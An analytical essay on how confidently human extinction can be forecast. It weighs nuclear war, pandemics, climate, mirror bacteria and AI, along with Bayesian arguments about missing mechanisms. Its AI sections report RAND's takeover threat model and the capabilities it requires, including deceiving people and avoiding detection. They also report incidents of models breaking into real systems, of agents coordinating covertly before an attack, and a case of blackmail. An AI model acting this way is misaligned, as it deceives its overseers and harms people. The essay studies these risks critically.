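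Past observations can sometimes rule out a mechanism before anyone runs the experiment. The Earth has always survived cosmic ray collisions with far more energy than those in particle colliders, so we can reject some people's fear that colliders might destroy it.

### Nuclear war

A nuclear war would most plausibly threaten everyone through *nuclear winter*, a habitat risk. Smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight for years and make harvests fail.

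In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Jon Reisner had earlier found much milder effects from a regional war. Its simulated fires produced less soot, and most of that soot stayed in the lower atmosphere, where rain soon removes it. Critics replied that the team had modelled a place with far less to burn than a dense South Asian city.

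The two results are not directly comparable, because Reisner's team studied a war with 100 fairly small bombs, while Xia's highest figures are for much larger wars. The dispute matters a great deal for how many people would starve but less for extinction, because even Xia's worst case leaves about 3 billion people alive. In her model, Australia could still feed its own population, although refugees would probably arrive there.

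According to Scientific American, RAND similarly found that detonating every nuclear warhead over the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also describe a slower route to extinction through capability risk, in which civilisation never recovers from a nuclear war and some later danger kills the survivors. Its probability depends on the later danger as well as the war, so it gives little support to a claim that nuclear war itself will almost certainly kill everyone by a given date.

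### Natural pandemics

A natural pandemic would start and spread without anyone's help, but it would be very unlikely to kill everyone. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 1–5% of the world's population. The deadliest outbreaks of diseases that pass between people have killed about 90% of those infected, and even if a disease that deadly infected everyone, more than 800 million people would survive.

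It would be unlikely to infect the whole world. If people meet less often as their numbers fall, a standard model of epidemics gives the share *s* who are never infected as

s = e^(−R(1 − s)),

where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R is 5, about 0.7% of people escape, which is 58 million out of 8.3 billion. The model assumes that everyone mixes freely. Real people live in separate places, some of them remote, and many would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening.

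Disease was a factor in only about 4% of the extinctions of other species recorded between 1500 and 2008. Nobody seems to have published a plausible account of how a natural disease alone could kill every human. Humanity's long survival also suggests that such an extinction is unlikely.

Engineered diseases are different because someone could choose their properties and release them deliberately. Expert opinion on the risk varies widely. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the risk of full extinction from engineered disease extremely low. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from it this century at about 1 in 30, which is still far below the probability that a confident claim of extinction implies.

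### Climate change

Climate change is already happening, it affects the whole planet, and its effects will outlast any food store. It is harder to explain how it would kill people in the places that suffer least. Greenland, northern Canada and much of Siberia could become much warmer and still be cool enough to live in. The warming also takes decades, so people have time to move and change their crops.

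In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had left the worst outcomes, including human extinction, "dangerously unexplored". They asked how warming might cause mass deaths, how one crisis might set off others, and whether climate change could cause a mass extinction of species. They proposed a programme of research into possible mechanisms but didn't claim to have shown that any of them would kill everyone.

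Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that scientists had already studied extreme warming heavily, often with emissions scenarios that now look implausibly high, and warned against overstating the danger. Kemp's team answered that severe warming was possible even with lower emissions, and that moderate warming could do great harm through war or failing states. Both sides have a point, since research on extreme temperatures can leave out how societies would break down at them, but that gap isn't evidence that people would die out.

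Some physical surprises remain possible. In one model, if carbon dioxide rose to about three times today's level, a common type of low cloud could break up and add around 8°C of warming. The researchers who built the model stress that this result is very uncertain. Even if it is right, a claim of extinction would still require showing that no region could feed a few thousand people. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both examined such scenarios and concluded that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low.

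### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms use only one form to build their proteins and only one to build their DNA. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 experts thought it would take at least a decade.

For years, scientists regarded mirror life mostly as an ambitious research goal. In December 2024, 38 of them, including some who had worked towards it, published a warning in *Science*. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, as might the organisms that normally eat bacteria. The bacterium could then spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists wrote that they had been sceptical at first, and called on researchers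 not to create such bacteria.

The argument changed their minds because specialists could check its links separately. Immunologists could check whether the immune system would detect the bacteria, and ecologists could check whether anything would limit their numbers. A warning only that "synthetic biology could go badly wrong" would have given them nothing to check.

The mechanism seems strong on reach and duration, since bacteria multiply and could persist in soil and water. It is uncertain how many people would die, whether crops could survive, and how well medicine and sealed shelters would work. The scientists warned of unprecedented harm, which is weaker than saying everyone would die. There is also no danger unless someone makes the bacteria. A forecaster who had given this route to extinction almost no probability before 2024 should have raised the estimate by a large factor, but the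 result would still have been far below 90%.

### RAND's study of AI

Vermeer's team at RAND, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis mentioned earlier that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. They published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their findings on three cases.

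| Case | Finding | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | "No plausible way" for AI to cause extinction | Too many people in too many places |
| Engineered disease | RAND could not rule it out | Reaching communities that isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | "A true extinction threat" | Hiding a huge industrial effort, and it is unclear what AI would add |

The heating case involves gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, so moving towards the poles would no longer save people. RAND called this case a potential falsification of its hypothesis. The team therefore ended up less sceptical than it began. It concluded that killing everyone would be very hard for AI but not impossible.

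RAND also found that an AI would need four capabilities:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as factories or weapons;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance.

An AI that killed most people would probably lose the power stations and data centres it depends on, and it would still have to find the survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would class this as an agency risk, and a planning opponent could anticipate how people would try to survive. Distance and isolation therefore protect people less well from a capable AI than from a virus.

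A forecaster who treated the four capabilities as independent would commit the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose each has a 20% chance. Multiplying them gives 0.16%. But an AI that could run power stations and repair its own machines would probably also be good at taking control of other systems and at deceiving people. If those two have an 80% chance once the AI can maintain itself, and the objective remains at 20%, the total is

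0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 2.6%,

which is 16 times higher. These numbers are only illustrations, and having all four capabilities would still not guarantee success.

The requirement for a hostile objective may be too strict. RAND says that extinction would not be plausible in its three cases unless somebody intended it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could kill everyone as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else. That would be a habitat risk, and the AI would need no interest in humans. But it would need enough industry to make the whole planet uninhabitable, so a mechanism without a hostile objective requires more physical power.

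The word "conclusively" also limits what RAND's hypothesis could show. A scenario might have a 30% chance of causing extinction without being conclusive. If no conclusive scenario exists, that counts against a claim of near-certainty, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

### The reply to RAND

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, published a rebuttal in 2025 called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would choose one of the three methods it studied. It argues that people can't predict what something much more intelligent than them would do. Yudkowsky often makes this point by comparing AI to a strong chess player, and it doesn't depend on any particular mechanism.

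Its other main objection is that an AI might take control first and cause extinction afterward. Conquerors rarely need to kill a whole population to control it. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population. An AI might likewise take control after killing few people or none, perhaps by manipulating the media or paying people to work for it. It could then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

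This is a good criticism of RAND's test. In RAND's scenarios, the AI has to hide because humans could still stop it. Once it had taken control, it would have less need to hide and could make people build and maintain whatever it needed, so two of the four capabilities would become much easier to obtain.

The link from control to extinction is still weak. The Dutch surrendered partly because most of them were more likely to survive if they did, and most did survive the occupation. People who learned that their new ruler meant to kill everyone would have no such reason to cooperate. In the rebuttal, extinction would follow "if desired", with no explanation of why the AI would desire it. One commenter on the rebuttal asked for a concrete example, and another thought the claim had shifted from extinction to loss of control. The claim also no longer has a date for extinction if the AI has unlimited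 time.

The rebuttal therefore gives good reason to think RAND overestimated the difficulty. It doesn't establish that extinction is probable, let alone almost certain.

### The four capabilities in 2026

Evidence from 2026 shows early forms of some of these capabilities, but nothing near the scale that RAND described.

The clearest evidence about objectives comes from AI systems that did harm while trying to complete an ordinary task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These faults weaken the assumption that an AI would do serious harm only if harm was its goal, though neither is an objective to kill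 everyone.

The same incidents are evidence about access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Running a company's factories would still take much more than breaking into its computers. That gap could narrow as robots spread, and RAND has warned that millions of them might be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

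As for hiding from people, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents communicated and worked together before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The details were public by August. Heating the planet would require hiding an industrial-scale operation for much longer.

The ability to operate without people looks the least developed. In June, the independent evaluator METR (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 some of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, though the tasks were too few to establish the upper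 limit of what it could do. Maintaining power stations, chip factories and supply chains without people would be far harder than those projects.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from the company's own models as a chain of separate claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive faults in their goals that nobody has noticed. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such faults. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the first two claims.

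Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they questioned the company's methods, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and found its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing.

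A low risk that depends on limited ability can rise as models improve. METR had access to much more company data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These reviews are strong evidence against a claim that the AI systems of mid-2026 would almost certainly kill everyone, but much weaker evidence about the far more capable superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

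## How far a missing mechanism should lower the estimate

For many confident claims of human extinction, nobody has described a complete mechanism. How far this should lower a forecaster's estimate depends on how much evidence the claimed probability needs and how hard anyone has looked for a mechanism.

### The evidence that 95% requires

The table gives the combined likelihood ratio that would move a forecaster from a starting probability to a higher one.

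| Starting probability | To reach 5% | To reach 50% | To reach 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.115% a century | 46 | 870 | 16,500 |
| 5% | none needed | 19 | 361 |

The 0.115% is the modest-confidence upper bound on natural extinction risk, inferred from humanity's 200,000 years of survival. It isn't a suitable starting point for engineered diseases or superintelligent machines, which humanity didn't face in that time. For asteroids and eruptions, the right starting point may be lower than 0.115%, which would make the ratios larger. For a new technology, a forecaster might start at 5%, near the top of the range that past inventions suggest, but that figure is a judgement.

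The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Five pieces that are each seven times more probable if the claim is true give a combined ratio of 7⁵, or 16,807, which is enough to raise a probability from 0.115% to 95%. Three such pieces give 343, which is almost enough to raise it from 5% to 95%. Five articles that repeat one argument count as one piece of evidence.

A single argument can hardly supply a ratio of 16,500, because people sometimes produce convincing arguments for false claims. Suppose a convincing argument for extinction would certainly turn up if the claim were true, but only one time in 100 if it were false. The ratio is then 100, which raises an estimate of 0.115% to about 10%, and one of 5% to about 84%. The result depends heavily on how often convincing arguments turn out to be wrong.

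### When the argument itself may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) studied this problem for very small risks. To allow for the chance that a risk calculation is wrong, it uses the same formula as the earlier example of the bomb that might have ignited the air. In the paper's example, this raises a safety report's estimate from one in a billion to just over one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a small probability is far larger than the probability itself.

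The same sum pulls very high estimates down, as Ord and colleagues note. Suppose an argument for extinction gives 99% if it is sound, and the forecaster would fall back to 1% if it isn't. With confidence *a* in the argument, the total is

0.99*a* + 0.01(1 − *a*).

To reach a total of 95%, the forecaster has to be about 96% confident in the argument. At 70% confidence, the total is about 70%. The fallback figure matters much less, since raising it from 1% to 20% lowers the required confidence only to about 95%.

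Confidence of 96% is sometimes reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. That is a lower limit on the share with serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. But other scientists can check the data in most of those papers, and they can't check an argument about an unbuilt machine in the same way.

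An argument can also fail at any of three levels that Ord and colleagues distinguish: its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which produces extra heat, so his answer would have been wrong even with perfect arithmetic. If an extinction argument has a 95% chance of being right at each level, it has an 86% chance of being sound overall, and the 99% falls to about 85%.

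A second argument can strengthen the case. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. The chance is lower if both rely on the same doubtful premise.

A feeling of certainty is a poor guide to whether an argument is sound. In experiments described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 20 to 1, or about 95%, they were right 72% of the time, and at a million to one they were right 90% of the time. In a second experiment, which began with a 20-minute lecture on probability, answers given at 20 to 1 were right 81% of the time.

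Those people were not experts, but experts can do badly too. In another study, seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none contained it.

### What a failed search shows

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a lethal route exists, meaning some way for the cause to reach and kill the last survivors. Researchers searching for a route have an 80% chance of finding it if it exists. If they find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.2, because a failed search had a 20% chance if the route exists and was certain if it doesn't. The odds fall from 1:1 to 0.2:1, a probability of 17%. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding an existing route, the ratio would be 0.8 and the probability would fall only to 44%.

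Even then, the 44% is only the chance that a route to extinction exists. If a route exists and the cause has a 50% chance of following it to its end, the chance of extinction would be 22%.

### Who has searched, and how hard

Particle colliders have had one of the most thorough searches for a mechanism of extinction, but it started late. Ord and colleagues found that no theory paper on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had treated them as a danger. The papers all assumed that any black hole would evaporate at once, so none examined what would happen if it didn't. Then other physicists proposed using colliders to test whether black holes do evaporate, and critics asked whether it was safe to assume that they would.

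In 2008 Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings looked directly. They used three arguments, each covering the case in which the ones before it failed:

1. Several different theories imply that such black holes would decay very quickly.
2. If they didn't decay, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they would not do. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would otherwise have stopped inside the Earth long ago.
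3. If both of those arguments are wrong, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's natural lifetime, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

A failed search of this kind is strong evidence, but it can still miss things. An earlier American collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case did not account for the observer selection effect. Their correction still left the risk very low.

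Other possible causes have had much less attention. RAND's study of AI had a team of three and covered three routes to extinction. In 2020, the lack of a published mechanism for extinction by mirror bacteria was weak evidence that none existed, because the search for one had hardly begun.

Slovic and colleagues list several routes to disaster that experts tend to miss. One is a single failure that disables several systems at once. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, but their cables ran close together, and one fire damaged all five. Shelters on different continents could similarly share a weakness, such as needing spare parts from the same factory.

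The searchers' motives also matter. Ord and colleagues warn that someone who hopes for a particular answer, whether safe or dangerous, is likely to build a model that gives it. They recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that it is real, with the teams taking turns to criticise each other's work. If people try hard to find a lethal route and fail, that is better evidence that none exists than a lack of reports from people who would prefer not to find one.

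Some researchers may also have found a route and kept quiet, because publishing it could help someone use it. Suppose a search has an 80% chance of finding a route if one exists, but half of those who find one would keep it secret. The public then has a 40% chance of hearing about an existing route. Hearing nothing should lower a 50% estimate that a route exists to 38%, rather than to the 17% that would be right if every discovery were published.

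It is hard to know how often this happens, because a well-kept secret leaves no public trace. Scientists could also keep quiet because they fear the public reaction. According to Slovic and colleagues, leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, soon regretted mentioning its remote risks in public. The frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and critics attacked the scientists who had raised the issue.

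Secrecy is a better excuse for leaving out details than for giving no mechanism at all. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria explained why immune systems might miss them, and nobody could build one from that explanation. Someone with a more dangerous finding could show it to a few specialists in confidence. If a speaker does neither, the forecaster has only the speaker's word that a mechanism exists.

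### Vivid stories and missing causes

People misjudge mechanisms in two opposite ways. They overrate a story because it is detailed, and they underrate causes that nobody has mentioned.

The best-known example of the first mistake is the *conjunction fallacy*, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who was outspoken and very bright, and had cared about social justice as a student. In one version of the test, 85% of students thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

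In 1982 they tried a similar test on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break with an invasion. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, so they rated the two events together as more than three times as probable as the break alone, even though the combination is less probable.

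In a related mistake, the *unpacking effect*, people judge an event more probable when someone divides it into parts. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes a 1997 study in which Rottenstreich and Tversky asked about death by murder. People gave a higher probability when the question mentioned murder by a stranger and murder by an acquaintance, although both versions covered the same deaths.

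*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that when people judge the parts of an event separately, the total exceeds their estimate for the whole by more as the number of parts grows, and it attributes this to random errors in memory. Suppose people judge how common something is by recalling cases, and misread each case 5% of the time. Something that occurs in 10% of cases will then seem to occur in 14%, because they wrongly count 5% of the other 90% and miss 5% of the real ones. If they instead judge five parts separately, each occurring in 2% of cases, each will seem to occur in 6.8%, and the total will be 34%. A long list of ways to die out could similarly raise a forecaster's estimate without adding any evidence.

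Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found the opposite mistake in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. One group saw the full version, which had six main causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw versions with three of the six causes removed. All the students estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged under each heading.

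If the students who saw a shortened tree had noticed the missing causes, they would have moved those causes' share to "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Group | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | What it should have been |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students, without starter, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
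| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, without starter, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share to "other" in the first case and 28% in the second, while the mechanics moved 41%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all.

Later research supports the idea that people judge by what comes to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and found that the main one was that people don't think of the missing causes. Some also weren't sure which heading a cause belonged under. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

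A forecaster who has read about war, disease and global warming will therefore probably give too little weight to routes to extinction that nobody has listed. But the fault-tree study doesn't show how much weight to add. Its "should have been" column comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from repair records, and a tree with more branches might have produced higher answers.

One partial remedy is to describe survival in as much detail as death. A forecaster who has listed six ways a disease might reach remote islands should also list six ways islanders might keep it out before estimating the probability of extinction.

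### Why the gap matters more at 95% than at 5%

A failed search for a mechanism is equally strong evidence against the claim for a confident forecaster and a cautious one, because it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the same factor whatever the starting estimate. If a search had an 80% chance of finding a mechanism for a true claim and no chance for a false one, its failure would lower an estimate of 95% to 79%, and one of 5% to 1%.

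Extinction can't be more probable than the existence of a route to it, so someone who puts extinction at 95% must be at least 95% sure that a route exists and almost sure that nothing would block it. Someone who doesn't know whether a route exists can't honestly give that estimate.

An unsure forecaster might reach an estimate of 5% by giving a 10% chance that a route to extinction exists and a 50% chance that the cause would follow it to the end. If a search has a 20% chance of detecting a route if one exists, and it finds nothing, the estimate should fall only to about 4%. A thorough search that finds nothing should lower it to about 1%.

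Someone can still defend 95% with a general argument that a route must exist even though nobody can name it. But that argument then has to justify the whole rise from 5% to 95% in place of a mechanism. This requires a likelihood ratio of 361, and the forecaster has to be about 96% sure that the argument is sound.

### Thorstad's objection

A 5% estimate also needs support. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised writers who defend a bold claim about the future by giving it a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, without much new evidence. He is mainly answering longtermists, who think protecting the far future should be a leading moral priority. If the future could contain an enormous number of people, even a 1% chance that a claim is true may seem enough to justify acting on it.

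Thorstad replies that anyone can invent such claims. He would readily give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. At most 100 incompatible claims can have a 1% probability each, so most of the claims people could invent must have far less. Bold claims also tend to combine several smaller ones. For example, one version of the "time of perils" hypothesis holds that existential risk is very high now, will fall by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or more. Three independent claims with a 1% chance each have only a one in a million chance of all being true.

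Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that nobody can completely rule out a dropped pencil destroying the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Even a small probability therefore needs some reason to think that one choice is more dangerous than the other. A kind of mechanism can provide that reason without a full scenario.

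The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the writers Thorstad criticised, says he was explaining how to handle uncertainty and used 1% only as an illustration. Someone who is 99% sure that little is at stake still has to consider the other 1%. He adds that people disagree about which claims are implausible, and that neither side can treat its own starting odds as the default. He also thinks that refusing to give a number amounts in practice to giving zero.

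Others reply that the probabilities don't have to be tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humans a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It adds that risk managers often have to rely on rough and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

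In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to another of Thorstad's papers, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog relies more on the size of the future. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² people, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸. An expected number that large may be a good reason to work on preventing extinction, but it doesn't make extinction more probable.

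Thorstad is right that a forecaster can't justify 5% just by calling it modest, since reaching even 5% from the natural-risk ceiling takes a likelihood ratio of 46. The number of experts who give high figures doesn't settle the matter unless they have reasons that others can check. But for AI, unlike the carols, an estimate of a few per cent has some support even without a complete mechanism, because past inventions give a rate of up to about 6% and RAND couldn't rule out extinction by an engineered disease.

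## Whether an outcome can be predicted without knowing the route

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people can be sure of an outcome without knowing the route to it. Their main example is Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human, which they discuss in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website. They couldn't predict its moves, because that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They think the same applies to an AI that steers events in the real world, and that as it gets smarter, people can be more sure it will achieve its goals even though its actions become harder to predict.

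It is common to predict an outcome without knowing the route to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than 1 in 10¹⁸. In his earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident they will arrive because he knows where the friend is trying to go.

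You can be surer of a game's result than of the moves that produce it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Suppose that on every turn you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and an imaginary second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but you should expect a much harder game against Deep Blue. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably reflects something you missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Knowing that an opponent is skilled and wants to win therefore helps you predict the result in a way that move probabilities alone do not.

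### The argument as premises

The argument for extinction starts from a condition, that somebody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. It then needs four premises:

1. The machine pursues goals that its makers did not intend.
2. Those goals conflict with people keeping control of the Earth and its resources.
3. The machine is so much more capable than people that it wins the conflict.
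4. Its victory leaves nobody alive anywhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise by comparing AI training with evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but left people craving ice cream. They support the third by comparing humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

Chess is evidence only for the third premise. The first two hold automatically in chess, because programmers build the engine to win and one player can win only if the other loses. Chess doesn't support the fourth, because a game ends at checkmate, usually with some of the loser's pieces still on the board. Even if the analogy were perfect, it would imply only that people lose control, not that they all die.

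Suppose someone gives the first, second and fourth premises a 90% chance each and the third a 70% chance, assuming each time that the earlier premises are true. The chance that all four are true is then 51%. If this person raises the third to 99% because of the chess example, the chance that all four are true rises only to 72%.

### Why people trust a chess engine

People are sure that Stockfish will win because chess engines have played an enormous number of games, under fixed rules, on a board of 64 squares. Yudkowsky could predict that Kasparov would beat an ordinary grandmaster because he knew Kasparov wanted to win and thought him strong enough to do it. The evidence for that strength was Kasparov's past results, and no superintelligence has a record of contests against humanity.

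Arbital also mentions an exception for very simple, closed games, where people may already know the best way to play. A superintelligence could only draw at noughts and crosses against a careful child. The analogy therefore depends on the real world being more like chess, in that greater intelligence keeps bringing greater power.

In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that the outcome can be predicted without knowing the route. He considers the machine's power the weakest part of the argument. Chess players can see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead, and both sides start with equal forces. In war or biology, he argues, even the cleverest people have to try things and see what happens, which takes time. Lee also sees a tension between Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that nobody,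 however clever, could predict the specific results of evolution and their guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA".

A computer program's success at poker weakens the point about seeing the whole board. In 2019 Pluribus beat leading professionals at the six-player game, in which players hide their cards. Hidden information can also help whichever side is better at deception. Lee's point about experiments is stronger, although slow experiments might only delay a capable machine.

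Lee adds that anyone can get an even chance against a chess engine by running a second copy and playing the moves it recommends. People could likewise ask other AIs for help against a dangerous one. Kraus's (2025) review for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, gives Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that people wouldn't know how to steer any of these systems, which might cooperate with one another instead. Lee's remedy therefore works only if the first premise is false for at least some powerful AIs.

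Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and what people will do before anyone builds a superintelligence. In a story in the book, an AI steals a copy of itself and uses biology laboratories to start a pandemic. Kraus points out that better security might stop the AI at each obstacle it overcomes. Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Kraus calls this premature, but also says it is too early for sceptics to declare victory.

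### Skill against a head start

Lee's remark about equal forces can be tested in chess, where a strong player can give a weaker one a head start by playing with fewer pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an ordinary amateur player, tried this against Stockfish 14 and found that an extra queen was enough to win nine games out of ten. The blogger argues that humanity, with a large enough head start, could likewise beat a cleverer AI.

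Other engines have since done much better. The Leela Chess Zero project runs versions of its engine adapted to play with missing pieces. The table combines titotal's games with results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025). In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the whole game.

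| The engine's handicap | Human opponent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish without a queen | titotal | titotal won 9 of 10 games |
| Stockfish without a rook | titotal | About 50 games before titotal's first win |
| Leela without a rook | Strong club players and masters, slow games | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
| Leela without a rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, blitz | Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 |
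| Leela without a knight | Hikaru Nakamura, then world no. 2, blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Leela without a queen, human without a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster, blitz | Xiong won 20–14 |

Several grandmasters tried the queen-for-knight challenge, and Xiong was the only player to come out ahead. In Jerusalem, players with an extra rook beat Leela only when they played almost perfectly.

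These results support titotal's general point that a large enough head start beats skill, but they also show how hard it is to guess what is large enough. An amateur needed an extra queen to beat Stockfish comfortably, but according to the Leela Chess Zero project, a human would have to be close to international master strength just to break even with Leela at those odds in blitz. People did far better against Leela in slow games than in fast ones, and a machine that thinks much faster than people would put them in the position of the blitz players.

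Chess players learned all this by playing, and the Leela bots had played more than a million games by December 2025. Nobody can use repeated trials to find out how much of a head start humanity would need, or whether it has one. titotal also assumes that people would discover a hostile AI early enough to use their advantage.

### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a broader complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They expect a theory about hostile superintelligence to make testable predictions about weaker machines, and they argue that a theory without any is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence.

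Yudkowsky and Soares list behaviour that they say fits their theory, including an AI model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are rare, and that they are human rather than signs of an alien mind. Whether the motives are human or alien matters little for extinction, because a single superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be a disaster, as one commenter on the essay noted.

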